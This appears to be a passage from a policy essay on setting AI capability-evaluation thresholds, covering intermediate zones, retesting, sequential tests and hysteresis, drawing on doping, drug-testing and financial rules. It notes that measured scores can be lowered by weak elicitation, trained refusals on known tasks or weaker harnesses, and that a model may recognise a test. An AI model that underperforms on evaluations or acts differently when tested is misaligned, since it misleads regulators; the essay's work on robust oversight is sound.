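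Testers can check for this problem by sorting tasks into families and seeing whether a model's successes cluster within them more than chance would explain. Real test suites have influential families, such as the few machine-learning research tasks that strongly affected METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. A published zone edge should therefore come with an estimate of the effective number of tasks, because the raw number overstates the test's precision.

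### Where do 50% and 65% come from?

The two reference rates rest on judgements about danger that statistics cannot supply. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a model with a true rate of 65% scores 56 or less, but it cannot show whether a model that solves 65% of hacking tasks could cripple a hospital.

In metrology, JCGM treats the legal limit as a fixed number and notes that uncertainty about the consequences of a wrong decision, which can make a limit hard to set, is unrelated to measurement uncertainty. ARC Evals lists what an AI regulator would need instead: a tolerable probability of catastrophe, an estimate of how likely a model with a given score is to cause one, and an adjustment for how much further the model could improve. Apart from one very cautious lower bound, it offered no mapping from scores to safeguards that it felt able to defend. Caputo and colleagues add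 that the cutoffs should depend on how much risk society will accept, which they do not think companies should decide alone.

Small changes in these judgements have large effects on the middle zone. If the dangerous rate is 60% instead of 65%, and nothing else changes, the zone grows from six scores to eleven (52 to 62). It then contains 38% of acceptable models and 65% of dangerous ones.

In anti-doping, too, changes of judgement have sometimes mattered more than measurement error. *Trends in Antidepressant, Anxiolytic, and Cannabinoid Use Among Italian Elite Athletes (2011–2023)* reports that in May 2013 WADA raised the threshold for THC, the main active substance in cannabis, from 15 to 150 nanograms per millilitre. The decision limit rose from 19 to 175. A reading of 100 had been more than five times the old decision limit and was well below the new one. Better measurement did not cause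 the change.

The salbutamol threshold has also been disputed. Cycling Weekly's *WADA defends salbutamol rules after criticism over Chris Froome case* reports that Ken Fitch, a scientist who helped establish the rules, admitted to a "terrible blunder" in the underlying research. WADA replied that two decades of published studies supported the threshold. The guard band of 0.2 µg/ml doesn't address this dispute, because it allows for errors in measuring an athlete's urine, not for errors in setting the threshold.

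A doubtful limit may still be better than none. *Are doping tests in sports trustworthy?* argues that without a defined decision limit, nobody can work out how often a test gives false positives or false negatives, and results vary between laboratories with different equipment. Many AI thresholds have no defined score and so have the same problems. Choosing 50% and 65% would at least give critics specific numbers to dispute.

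### Do three zones remove the cliff?

The rules can be compared on a scale where no duties are a burden of 0 and full duties are a burden of 100. Under a single cutoff at 60, the burden jumps from 0 to 100 between 59 and 60 successes. With a middle zone from 57 to 62 and a burden there of 50, it jumps by 50 at 57 successes and by another 50 at 63. A continuous schedule could instead raise the burden by 5 points per success, from 0 at 50 successes to 100 at 70.

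A developer doesn't know in advance what score a model will get, so the average burden over many possible tests is also worth comparing.

| True success rate | Single cutoff at 60 | Three zones, middle burden 50 | Continuous schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 55% | 18 | 22 | 27 |
| 60% | 54 | 54 | 50 |
| 65% | 87 | 83 | 73 |
| 70% | 99 | 97 | 91 |

Average burden would rise smoothly with true capability under all three rules. It would rise most steeply under the single cutoff and least steeply under the continuous schedule, with the three zones close to the single cutoff. Noise in the test already smooths out the cliff *on average*, so replacing the cutoff with three zones changes the average burden by at most 5 points.

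The zones make a bigger difference to how much the burden depends on luck. For a model with a true rate of 60%, the standard deviation of the burden is 50 points under the single cutoff, 37 with three zones and 24 under the continuous schedule. Fewer developers would face the full burden or none because of a few lucky or unlucky tasks.

Zones change disagreements between testers in a similar way, producing more small disputes and fewer large ones. If two parties each test the 60% model once, on separately drawn tasks, they will disagree about 50% of the time under the single cutoff, and every disagreement will be between no duties and full duties. With three zones, they will disagree more often, about 64% of the time, because their results can fall on opposite sides of either edge. But one party will find no duties and the other full duties only 15% of the time.

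All of this assumes that the middle burden is halfway. If the middle burden is *B*, one edge has a jump of *B* and the other has a jump of 100 − *B*, so the larger jump is always at least 50. If *B* is 10, the average burdens are close to those of a single cutoff at 63. If *B* is 90, they are close to those of a single cutoff at 57. In both cases, a developer would face a small step at one edge and a cliff at the other, even though the rule still has three zones.

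WADA's system has a very light middle zone. A result between the threshold and the decision limit is reported as negative, though the athlete may be tested more often. A result just above the decision limit usually means the athlete is guilty of a violation. The guard band protects athletes from measurement error very well, but it moves the cliff without lowering it much.

With AI, the opposite mistake is also likely. ARC Evals suggests that when a preliminary evaluation reaches a level of concern, the right response will often be to pause and develop better evaluations. For a company racing to release a product, a pause of several months could cost more than the full safeguards. The middle zone would then be the worst result for the developer, who might prefer a score of 63 to one of 62.

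Bank regulation comes closer to a real intermediate zone. The amber surcharge for trading desks is about half the full increase in capital, and the penalty for five backtesting exceptions is 40% of the maximum. An AI regulator could likewise build the intermediate zone out of duties that come in degrees, such as monitoring. It could keep all-or-nothing duties, such as a ban on releasing the weights, for the highest zone, but those duties will still have a cliff wherever the edge lies.

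A continuous schedule removes the cliff for any duty that can be divided finely enough. ARC Evals favours a continuous measure of capability, partly because it shows how close a developer is to needing new safeguards, although the protocol still converts scores into thresholds for action. Under the continuous schedule in the table, however, acceptable models bear an average burden of 10, twice as much as with three zones. Each extra success also changes the duties, so a developer always has at least a small incentive to contest a task.

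### Do firms stay just below a threshold?

A large jump in duties can change how companies behave before anyone tests them. Many French labour regulations begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) showed that unusually many firms stop just short of that size. The American tax on cars with poor fuel economy rises in steps, and *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers responded similarly, with more cars than expected rated just on the lower-tax side of a step.

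An AI developer controls training compute about as closely as an employer controls the number of staff, so it could end a training run just below 10²⁵ operations in the same way. This would be harder to prove, because economists can compare thousands of French firms but only a few dozen AI models are anywhere near the EU's threshold. Developers also choose the size of a training run for other reasons, such as cost and the supply of chips.

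A capability score is harder to aim at, because the developer cannot control chance variation in the result. To have less than a 5% chance of scoring 60 or more, a model needs a true rate no higher than about 51%, so a cautious developer would have to stay about nine points below a single cutoff. It is good if the developer does this by making the model less capable of dangerous tasks. But weak elicitation could lower the measured rate just as much without making the model safer.

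Three zones reduce this temptation only modestly. Lowering the measured rate from 60% to 55% cuts the average burden by 36 points under a single cutoff, 31 with three zones and 23 under the continuous schedule. A second edge also gives developers a second target, since one who cannot get a model into the lowest zone may still try to keep it out of the highest. Regulators should look for scores that bunch just below either edge and check the elicitation behind them with particular care.

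## What should happen to a model that lands in the intermediate zone?

Evaluators should test the model again on new tasks and combine the results with the old ones. Limited safeguards should apply in the meantime, and full duties should apply if there is still no answer by a fixed date. On the 100-task test with an intermediate zone from 57 to 62, one more batch of 100 tasks removes nearly all the uncertainty due to chance.

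The regulator has to write the rules for this before seeing any score, because afterwards each side knows which rule would favour it. Seven decisions matter most:

| Decision | A possible rule for the 100-task test |
|---|---|
| Who retests | A second laboratory, using settings agreed in advance |
| Which tasks | 100 new tasks from a sealed reserve |
| How many times | Once |
| How to combine the results | Add both batches, with full duties from 117 successes out of 200 |
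| Safeguards in the meantime | Extra monitoring, limited access, no release of the weights |
| Deadline | 30 working days |
| If doubt remains | Full duties apply |

### Why the best of several results can't count

Suppose a developer may take the 100-task test five times, with new tasks each time, and submit only the lowest score. A model with a true success rate of 60% scores in the lowest zone (56 or less) about 24% of the time. The chance that it does so at least once in five tests is 1 − (1 − 0.237)⁵, or about 74%, even though each test is as accurate as before.

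Pooling treats the five tests as one test of 500 tasks. If the developer requires an *average* of 56 or less, the same model meets that requirement only about 4% of the time.

| True success rate | One test in the lowest zone | At least one of five in the lowest zone | Average of five is 56 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (acceptable) | 90% | Over 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 24% | 74% | 4% |
| 65% (dangerous) | 4% | 18% | Less than 0.01% |

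Pooling also helps the developer of an acceptable model, because five pooled tests are more likely than one to clear it. It protects developers against a regulator who keeps testing until a model fails. A model with a true rate of 55% reaches the highest zone in about 6.5% of single tests, but the chance that it does so at least once in five tests is more than a quarter.

Pooling doesn't help enough if one side can choose when to stop, because a developer who keeps adding batches until the running average dips below 57 still gets several chances. The rule must therefore either fix the number of batches in advance or use stricter limits that account for repeated checks.

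### Testing until a drug passes

Drug manufacturers have faced this problem for decades. They test each batch before selling it, for example to check that it contains between 90% and 110% of the labelled amount of the active ingredient. A result outside the range could mean a bad batch or a mistake in the laboratory.

In 1993, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey ruled against Barr Laboratories in a dispute over drug test results outside the range, *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*. The government argued that a batch should fail if it had a single such result and nobody could show the result was invalid. Judge Alfred Wolin thought this extreme, since one bad tablet in a million tested would be enough to fail a batch. But he also rejected Barr's procedure, in which two other analysts retested the sample when an investigation found no clear laboratory error.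 If both retests passed, Barr averaged the three results and released the batch if the average passed too.

Under that procedure, a company could release a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91. One witness called it a "real gamble" to assume that the true value was 91, because all three results were within the precision of the instrument. The court accepted that further tests could outweigh an unexplained bad result, but said that three passes out of four or five out of six were not enough, while seven out of eight might be. It also held that a company's procedure must set a point at which retesting ends and the company rejects the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory.

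Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms* reports that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included relevant parts of the ruling in its guide for inspecting laboratories. The agency's current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), condemns "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it passes and then ignoring the earlier failures. The company should set the maximum number of retests in advance and not change it in response to the results. A second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, should often do some of the retests. If the company finds no error in the first test, it has no scientific basis for discarding that result in favour of later passes, and must consider all the results.

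The court and the agency differ on how rigid the plan should be. The court thought it inappropriate to apply one retesting rule to every case, because the right amount of testing depends on the product's history and the type of test. That is reasonable, but a regulator can allow for this by writing different rules for different kinds of test. If the parties choose the number of retests after seeing a score, they will bargain over it.

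The FDA is wary of averages because they hide variation. Results of 89, 90 and 91 have the same average as 80, 85 and 105, but the first set tends to confirm a weak batch, while the second suggests an unreliable test. Wolin was more willing to accept averages for microbiological tests, which vary more than chemical ones. AI evaluations are similarly variable, so pooling is appropriate, but the laboratories should still report each score separately. If a model's true success rate is 60%, fewer than 4% of pairs of 100-task scores will differ by at least 15 points by chance alone. A gap that large is a reason to compare the laboratories' software and settings before pooling their results.

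AI evaluators also should not copy the drug rules on which sample to retest. Drug companies normally retest the original sample, and need evidence that it was unrepresentative before taking a new one from the batch. That makes sense when the main doubt is about the laboratory's work. In an AI evaluation, much of the doubt comes from the choice of tasks, so the retest should use new tasks.

### How many more tasks does a borderline model need?

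Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, described a test that continues only while the result is in doubt. After each observation, the tester accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or makes another observation. In an AI capability test, accepting the hypothesis would mean no duties, rejecting it would mean full duties, and making another observation would mean giving the model another task.

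The sequential probability ratio test, as statisticians call Wald's method, works in four steps:

1. Choose an acceptable and a dangerous success rate. Here they are again 50% and 65%.
2. Choose the error limits. Here at most 1% of acceptable models should get full duties (α), and at most 5% of dangerous models should get none (β).
3. Start with a ratio of 1. Multiply it by 0.65/0.50 = 1.3 after each success and by 0.35/0.50 = 0.7 after each failure. The ratio shows how much more likely the results are from a dangerous model than from an acceptable one.
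4. Impose full duties if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α = 95. Impose none if it falls to β/(1 − α), or about 0.05. Otherwise, run another task.

Taking logarithms turns the two limits into straight lines. After *n* tasks, full duties apply at 0.576*n* + 7.36 or more successes, and no duties apply at 0.576*n* − 4.82 or fewer.

| Tasks so far | No duties | Keep testing | Full duties |
|---|---|---|---|
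| 50 | 23 or fewer | 24 to 36 | 37 or more |
| 100 | 52 or fewer | 53 to 64 | 65 or more |
| 150 | 81 or fewer | 82 to 93 | 94 or more |
| 200 | 110 or fewer | 111 to 122 | 123 or more |

At 100 tasks, the undecided range is wider than the zone from 57 to 62, although both use the same error limits. It is wider because checking the score after every task gives a lucky or unlucky streak many chances to end the test. The range stays about 12 successes wide as the test continues, so as a share of the tasks it shrinks from 12% at 100 tasks to 6% at 200.

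A model with 60 successes out of 100 has a ratio of about 4.4, which favours the dangerous rate but is far below 95. If it then takes another 100 tasks, it will end with full duties if it solves 63 or more of them, and with none if it solves 50 or fewer, unless it crosses a limit earlier. Wald's approximations, which run slightly low, give the average amount of testing:

| True success rate | Average tasks from the start | Average further tasks after 60 out of 100 | Chance of full duties, from the start |
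|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62 | 87 | 1% |
| 55% | 117 | 139 | 14% |
| 60% | 142 | 123 | 67% |
| 65% | 91 | 66 | 95% |

A test of fixed length would need about 170 tasks to meet the same error limits. According to ISO (2006), an international sampling standard since withdrawn, sequential plans have the smallest average sample among plans with similar statistical properties. Sequential testing saves many tasks when a model is clearly acceptable or clearly dangerous, but far fewer when it is borderline. Some borderline models will also need far more tasks than the average, so the test needs a maximum length. The later standard, ISO (2017), includes a step for setting such limits, called "curtailment values".

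Nine failures in a row at the start of Wald's test are enough to clear a model, so a developer who can influence the order of the tasks could benefit from putting the hardest ones first. A software fault that made every task fail would also clear the model. The tester should shuffle the tasks and require a minimum number, perhaps 50, before any decision.

### A simpler plan with two batches

AI evaluators usually run many tasks at once, so testing in two batches may suit them better than deciding after every task. Inspectors already work this way under an American rule for food containers, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. An inspector checks 228 containers, accepts the lot if there are no defects, and rejects it if there are three or more. If there are one or two, the inspector checks another 288 containers and judges all 516 together.

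On the AI test, a first score of 56 or less would mean no duties and a score of 63 or more would mean full duties. A model that scored from 57 to 62 would take 100 new tasks, and full duties would apply if it solved at least 117 of the 200. If a model solved 60 tasks in the first batch, full duties would apply if it solved at least 57 in the second.

The second batch clears about 94% of the acceptable models that landed in the zone and catches about 96% of the dangerous ones. Over both stages, about 1.2% of acceptable models get full duties and 5.0% of dangerous models get none, close to the original limits of 1% and 5%. Testing takes an average of 109 tasks for an acceptable model, 126 for a dangerous one and 146 for a model with a true rate of 60%. Every model gets a clear result, but the 60% model gets full duties 64% of the time, so its result still depends largely on luck.

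A second batch does not always make a test more accurate. RAC's *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), a guide from the US Defense Department's Reliability Analysis Center, describes a test in which 20 devices run for a set time. The tester accepts the design if 16 or more survive and rejects it if 13 or fewer do. With 14 or 15 survivors, the tester tries 20 more and accepts the design if at least 33 of the 40 survive. Compared with a single test that requires 16 survivors, this reduces the chance of rejecting a good design from 4.3% to 1.8%. But by the same formula, the chance of accepting a bad design rises from 63% to 67%, because only designs that would have failed get a second batch. An AI retest would have the same bias if only developers with bad results could ask for one. The AI plan avoids this by sending every model in the zone to a second batch, including those that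 a single cutoff at 60 would have cleared.

### What applies while the doubt remains?

After 200 tasks, chance alone need not leave a case unresolved. A case can still remain unresolved if two laboratories each get consistent results that differ from the other's, if the model seems to recognise the test, or if a slower study of human users has not finished. The rule then needs a default, and there are three main choices.

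If full duties apply until the developer clears the model, uncertainty counts against the developer, as it originally did against banks in Basel's yellow zone. Drug companies face a similar default, since a batch with unsatisfactory results after retesting must be rejected or held for further investigation. The case for this default is strongest when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm. If a miss does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 10, full duties lead to less expected harm than no duties whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10/110, or about 9%. The default also gives developers a reason to cooperate quickly. Its drawback is that the developer of an acceptable model bears the burden of every week of delay, even when the testing laboratory caused it.

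The opposite default is to impose no duties until someone shows that the model is dangerous. This is better if false alarms do serious harm and misses are easy to correct. A company that falls three months behind a competitor because of a false alarm can't recover that time. If the model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can add safeguards later, although it can't undo harm that users have already caused. If a miss and a false alarm were equally harmful, imposing no duties would lead to less expected harm whenever the chance of danger was below 50%. But this default rewards a developer for delaying the retest, and it is a poor choice if the developer could release the model's weights before then.

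Imposing limited duties until a deadline can be better than imposing full duties or none. Suppose limited duties prevent 80% of the harm from a miss and impose 30% of the burden of full duties. With the values assumed above for harm and burden, they give the lowest expected total of the two when the chance that the model is dangerous is between about 4% and 26%. If one model in ten is dangerous, that chance is 7% after a score of 57, 21% after 59 and 33% after 60. Limited duties would then be the best choice for scores from 57 to 59, and full duties for scores from 60 to 62.

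A regulator might still prefer limited duties across the whole zone, because a developer may need longer to meet the full duties than a laboratory needs to retest the model. That argument applies only if the wait is short. The limited duties should focus on irreversible steps, such as releasing the weights, and on protections that a company can switch on quickly. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra took a similar form, and the company announced its final classification 25 days later.

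Without a deadline, limited duties can become permanent through neglect. The Barr ruling required companies to finish investigating a suspect result within thirty business days. A later consent order, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet, required Barr to report most such results to the FDA within three working days of finding the cause or 30 days of the first result, whichever came first. A reporting deadline like this stops a company from withholding a bad result by leaving its investigation open.

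When the deadline passes, full duties are the better default for severe dangers, because the developer controls access to the model and usually knows best how to bring out its full capabilities. If the testing laboratory caused the delay, a single short extension of the limited duties would be fairer. For milder dangers, the limited duties could lapse instead, provided the developer had supplied everything the testers asked for.

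### Leaked tasks and slow studies

Every retest uses up tasks, because once a developer has seen a task, later models may be trained on it, either by accident or because somebody wants a particular score. The two-batch plan needs 200 tasks, and METR's whole suite has only about 230.

Even a few leaked tasks can cause false alarms or misses in a test of dangerous abilities. If a model with a true rate of 50% has memorised the answers to ten of the 100 tasks, its chance of scoring above the lowest zone rises from about 10% to 38%, and its chance of scoring in the highest zone rises from 0.6% to about 6%. If a developer instead trains a dangerous model with a true rate of 65% to refuse ten known tasks, its chance of scoring in the lowest zone rises from 4% to about 33%.

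The FDA advises companies to take an original sample large enough for further tests. AI evaluators could likewise write 200 tasks at the start and have an outside laboratory keep half of them sealed. The reserve should have the same mix of skills and difficulty as the first batch, or the pooled score would be hard to interpret. After a retest, the laboratory should retire the used tasks or keep them only for practice. A model that does much better or worse on old tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty has probably seen the old ones. The cost of replacing tasks is also a good reason to limit retests, even when pooling has removed the statistical advantage of extra ones.

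The other limit is time. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a routine evaluation, which fits within thirty working days. The trial with novices in biology took eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, so a developer may replace a model before such a study of it is finished.

Developers shouldn't be able to escape an unresolved result by releasing a new version. The laboratory needs a fixed copy of the original model for the retest, since scores from different versions can't be pooled. The successor should start with the same limited duties unless its own tests place it clearly above or below the zone. A slow study that finishes after the replacement can still be informative. If it finds that the old model was dangerous, a more capable successor probably is too, unless the developer has removed the dangerous ability. A finding that the old model was safe is much weaker evidence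 about a more capable successor.

Slow studies are better for checking where the zone's edges should be than for deciding individual cases. If a study finds that a model that scored only 52 on the quick test gives novices substantial help, the regulator knows the zone starts too high. It can then lower the zone's lower edge for the next model without waiting for another trial.

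## What does hysteresis add, and when should a duty be lifted?

Hysteresis keeps a model's duties from switching on and off with every retest. On the 100-task test, a model with a true success rate of 60% would change status in about half of all quarters under a single cutoff at 60. If duties start at 63 successes and end only after two consecutive results of 56 or less, the same model would change status in about 8% of quarters. But duties also last longer, including those triggered by bad luck. A regulator should therefore lift a duty after repeated low results under strong elicitation, or immediately if someone finds a specific error in the original test.

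### Thermostats and Schmitt triggers

An air conditioner that switched at exactly 24 °C would start and stop whenever the temperature drifted slightly above or below 24, perhaps several times a minute. A thermostat avoids this by starting the machine at, say, 25 °C and stopping it at 23 °C. Between those temperatures, the machine stays as it was, on or off.

Electronics engineers use the same method in the Schmitt trigger, a circuit that turns a noisy voltage into a clean on-off signal. The output switches on when the voltage rises above an upper level, and switches off only when the voltage falls below a lower one. Fluctuations smaller than the gap between the levels can't switch the output back and forth.

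For an AI duty, the upper level is the entry threshold and the lower one is the exit threshold. Hysteresis is somewhat less reliable here than in a circuit, where an engineer can usually make the gap much larger than the noise. Scores near 60 on the 100-task test have a standard deviation of about five tasks, so a borderline model's score will still sometimes drop from 63 to 56 by chance.

Hysteresis makes a model's status depend on its past results, which an intermediate zone alone doesn't require. A model that scores 59 gets scrutiny under a plain three-zone rule, whatever it scored last time, but keeps its existing status under hysteresis.

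The retest zone and the hysteresis band can share the same edges. A new model has no past status, so it would take a second batch of tasks if its first score was from 57 to 62, as in the retest plan described earlier. If a model scored in that range later, it would take a second batch if it had no duties, but would keep its duties if it already had full ones.

### How often does a borderline model change status?

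Suppose a laboratory tests the same model every quarter on 100 new tasks. Let *a* be the chance that a model without duties scores high enough to enter, and *b* the chance that a model with duties scores low enough to leave. A spell without duties then lasts 1/*a* quarters on average, and a spell with duties lasts 1/*b*. Each full cycle contains two changes of status, so:

Changes per quarter = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

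For the 60% model under a single cutoff at 60, *a* is 0.54 and *b* is 0.46, so duties start or end in 50% of quarters. If duties start at 63 and end at 56 or less, *a* is 0.31 and *b* is 0.24, and this falls to 27% of quarters.

If duties are lifted only after two low results in a row, the average time under duties grows from 1/*b* to (1 + *b*)/*b*². For the 60% model, it grows from about 4 quarters to 22, and the rate at which the model's status changes falls to 8%.

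| True success rate | Single cutoff at 60 | Three zones without memory | In at 63, out at 56 | In at 63, out after two results of 56 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (acceptable) | 6% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| 55% | 30% | 51% | 12% | 10% |
| 60% | 50% | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| 65% (dangerous) | 22% | 44% | 7% | 0.3% |

Three zones without hysteresis produce more status changes than a single cutoff, because there are two edges to cross. Many of those changes are small, between neighbouring zones, but they can still burden a developer that has to add and remove monitoring every few months. An intermediate zone reduces large errors at a single test, but hysteresis is needed to keep the status stable over time.

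Requiring a second low result also protects the public. A dangerous model with a true rate of 65% scores 56 or less about 4% of the time. If one low score were enough, and the model were tested four times a year, there would be about a 15% chance that its duties would be lifted within a year. Requiring two low scores in a row cuts that chance to about 0.4%.

These figures assume that each quarterly test uses new tasks. If the laboratory reused its tasks, and the choice of tasks accounted for three quarters of the variance in a score (as it did for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study of repeated runs), a dangerous model that scored low once would score low again about 40% of the time, so the second result would add much less evidence than it appeared to. But quarterly testing with new tasks requires 400 tasks a year, so a regulator may have to settle for two tests a year.

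Adding the two results is slightly better than requiring both to be low. A rule that lifts duties at 109 or fewer successes out of 200 clears about 91% of acceptable models at the first opportunity, compared with 82% under the two-in-a-row rule. Both rules clear about 0.15% of dangerous models. The laboratory should still report the two scores separately, as with any pooled retest.

### Companies, websites and species

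Several existing rules make a status harder to lose than to gain. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) classifies listed companies by public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Under LegalFix's *§ 240.12b-2*, a company becomes an "accelerated filer", with earlier reporting deadlines, at a float of $75 million, and enters the "large accelerated" class at $700 million. The float is a noisy measure because it depends on the share price on a single day each year.

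The exit levels are lower than the entry levels. In 2020, the SEC raised the exit level from $50 million to $60 million for accelerated filers and from $500 million to $560 million for large accelerated filers. Both are now 80% of the entry level, up from 67% and 71%. The narrower gap lets a shrinking company leave its class sooner, but it also makes the company more likely to return soon after, because a small company's shares can easily move by 20% in a year.

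In May 2026, the SEC also proposed a time requirement. According to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026), a company would enter the large class only after its float had been at least $2 billion for two consecutive years. Mondaq describes a similar rule for a new class of small filers, who would move in or out only after their assets had been on the same side of a $35 million limit at two annual readings. Waiting for a second reading before imposing a duty does little harm when the duty is an audit, but for a model that might help someone build a weapon, the wait would leave the public unprotected after the first warning.

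The EU's Digital Services Act uses the same user threshold for entry and exit but adds a waiting period for exit. The European Commission can designate an online platform or search engine as "very large" when it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission must end the designation if the service stays below that number for "an uninterrupted period of one year".

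The rule has had little practice. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) counts 25 designations and one termination, and finds the threshold well calibrated. Many services are nowhere near the line, such as the shopping site Shein with 108 million users, so their status would be stable under almost any rule. But PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* lists the games platform Roblox at 46.6 million. Without the one-year condition, a drop of 4% could release Roblox and a small recovery could bring it back. (ChatGPT's own designation as a very large search engine depends on its reach, and says nothing about dangerous abilities.)

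The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the Red List, which sorts species by their risk of extinction. IUCN (2012) allows a species to move to a lower category of threat only if it has met none of the higher category's criteria for at least five years. A move to a higher category should happen "without delay". Assessors can also correct an original classification that was wrong without delay, but they first have to check the species against all the criteria.

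Factories use hysteresis when they inspect goods in batches. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* charts the rules in the main international standard. An inspector moves from normal to tightened inspection when two batches fail within five consecutive batches, and returns to normal after five consecutive batches pass. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the inspector stops using this inspection to accept deliveries.

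| Status | Entry | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated filer | Float of $75 million | Float below $60 million |
| Large accelerated filer | Float of $700 million | Float below $560 million |
| Very large platform | 45 million users | Below 45 million for a full year |
| Higher category of threat | Any one criterion met | No criterion met for five years |
| Tightened inspection | Two failed batches in five or fewer | Five passed batches in a row |

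The factory rule relies on a steady supply of results. ISO (1999) intends the scheme for a series of batches long enough for the switching rules to apply, and says its purpose is to put economic and psychological pressure on suppliers to keep quality up. A factory may ship five batches in a week, but five quarterly AI evaluations take more than a year, and by then the developer may have replaced the model twice. An exit rule for AI therefore has to get more information from fewer tests, for example by using longer tests or pooling results.

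### When protection lowers the reading

The woylie, a small Australian marsupial, illustrates the risk of lifting protection too early. Mongabay's *Study highlights dangers of declaring conservation success too soon* (2025) reports that the species moved to a lower-risk category in 1996. Its population then fell by 90%, and it was critically endangered by 2008. After more conservation work, its status improved to near threatened in 2024.

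The order of events doesn't prove that the change of category caused the collapse. The evidence is also limited because such improvements are rare. Fuller Lab's *A good problem to have* reports that only 15% of genuine category changes between 2007 and 2024 were moves to lower risk. Still, the case illustrates a general problem. If protection is keeping a species safe, a good reading under protection is weak evidence that the species will be safe without it.

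An AI model can create the same false impression. Suppose a developer responds to its new duties by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The model solves fewer tasks in the next evaluation, and the developer asks the regulator to lift the duties. But the score fell because of the refusals, and the developer might not maintain them once it no longer has a duty to. An exit test should therefore measure the model with its safeguards switched off, or after a serious attempt to remove them.

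Testers should also put at least as much effort into the exit test as into the entry test. A developer that wants a duty lifted has an incentive to choose a weaker harness, which can make a model appear far less capable, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. An outside laboratory should choose the settings and use any better tools that have appeared since the entry test.

### What has changed since the duty began?

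A request to lift a duty can rest on four different claims, and each needs different evidence.

In the simplest case, the same model is tested again. Its ability under fixed conditions hasn't changed, so a lower score reflects chance, a change of method or a first score that was too high. The best evidence is the total of all valid tests. A model that came under the duties by solving 63 of 100 tasks and then solves 50 of the next 100 has a total of 113 out of 200, below the two-batch plan's line of 117. The regulator then has a good reason to lift the duties, provided it fixed the number of tests in advance.

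For a fixed model, hysteresis partly substitutes for good record-keeping. If the laboratory could pool every result, the model's status would stabilize without separate entry and exit thresholds. Separate thresholds are more useful when old and new results aren't fully comparable, which will often be the case as elicitation improves.

When a model under full duties is trained further, the new version should keep those duties until its own results justify lifting them. A new version of a model in the intermediate zone should likewise keep that model's limited duties. A much smaller model from the same company should be classified afresh, because sharing a developer with the larger model is poor evidence that it has the same abilities. If the developer claims to have removed a dangerous ability from a new version, the laboratory should test how easily further training restores it.

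Other duties attach to the developer, such as running a secure data centre or reporting incidents to a government. These resemble the duties of a very large platform and should be lifted slowly. Dismantling a security team after one low score and hiring it again six months later would be wasteful. The developer's status should also depend on which models it still holds. Withdrawing a dangerous model from sale doesn't protect the weights from theft, so the security duty should last until the developer has deleted them or the model no longer counts as dangerous.

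Finally, the world's defenses may improve while the model stays the same. Laboratories that make DNA to order might screen every request, or software companies might fix most of the flaws that the model can exploit. The same score could then correspond to less danger. The regulator should then raise the capability threshold rather than wait for two low scores, because the model's score would not change.

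The evidence in that case has to be about the defences. Before raising the threshold, a regulator might require the screening to have worked for a year, including against testers who try to get around it. If the defences later fail, the regulator should lower the threshold immediately. It should also distinguish better defences from a worse baseline. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, another one may add less danger, but the public is no better protected. OpenAI's High threshold for biology keeps the baseline fixed by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021.

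### Reassessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has an exit procedure for general-purpose models that the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk. Under Article 52, the developer can ask for a reassessment once six months have passed since the designation. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account and may reassess the model. If it keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again.

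Reassessment uses the same criteria as before to decide whether the model can still be considered to present systemic risks, so the Act has no lower exit threshold. Its hysteresis comes from the waiting period and from the requirement that the developer give new reasons.

This procedure covers models that the Commission designates by its own decision. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is instead presumed to qualify, and its training compute will never go down. Its developer can argue that the model is an exception when notifying the Commission. The Commission can also change the compute threshold, which could change the status of many models at once.

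Six months is a reasonable wait if a developer wants another attempt at the same argument, but it is a poor rule for an obvious mistake, such as a grading fault discovered a week after the decision. It's also debatable whether a fault that existed all along counts as a new reason. Allowing immediate correction of errors, as the IUCN does, would improve the procedure.

### Is it fair to treat two equal models differently?

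Suppose two developers' models both solve 59 tasks in the latest test. One developer has full duties because its model solved 63 the quarter before, and the other has none because its model solved 54. The two could compete for the same customers, and the first would reasonably ask why it has to pay for safeguards when the second doesn't.

The models have equal scores on the latest test, but a regulator who ignored the earlier test would discard half the evidence. Over both tests, the first model solved 122 of 200 tasks, a result about 66 times as likely from a dangerous model with a true success rate of 65% as from an acceptable one with a rate of 50%. The second solved 113, a result about four times as likely from the acceptable model as from the dangerous one.

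The objection gets stronger as the history gets older. If both models score 60 in each of the next four quarters, their totals will be 362 and 353 out of 600, or 60.3% and 58.8%, so the evidence will hardly separate them. Under the rule with two low results, one model would still keep its duties and the other would remain free of them, because neither would have crossed an edge since.

A fixed review date would limit this unfairness. After a year, for instance, the regulator could reclassify every unchanged model by its pooled results, using a single cutoff. Some pairs of models would still fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, but because of their pooled results rather than the order of their scores.

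Hysteresis reduces how often developers come under new duties, but it also raises the stakes of the first classification. A developer that expects to carry duties for years has more reason to dispute a score of 63 than one that can try again next quarter. This is another reason to confirm a borderline entry with a second batch and to keep the interim safeguards light.

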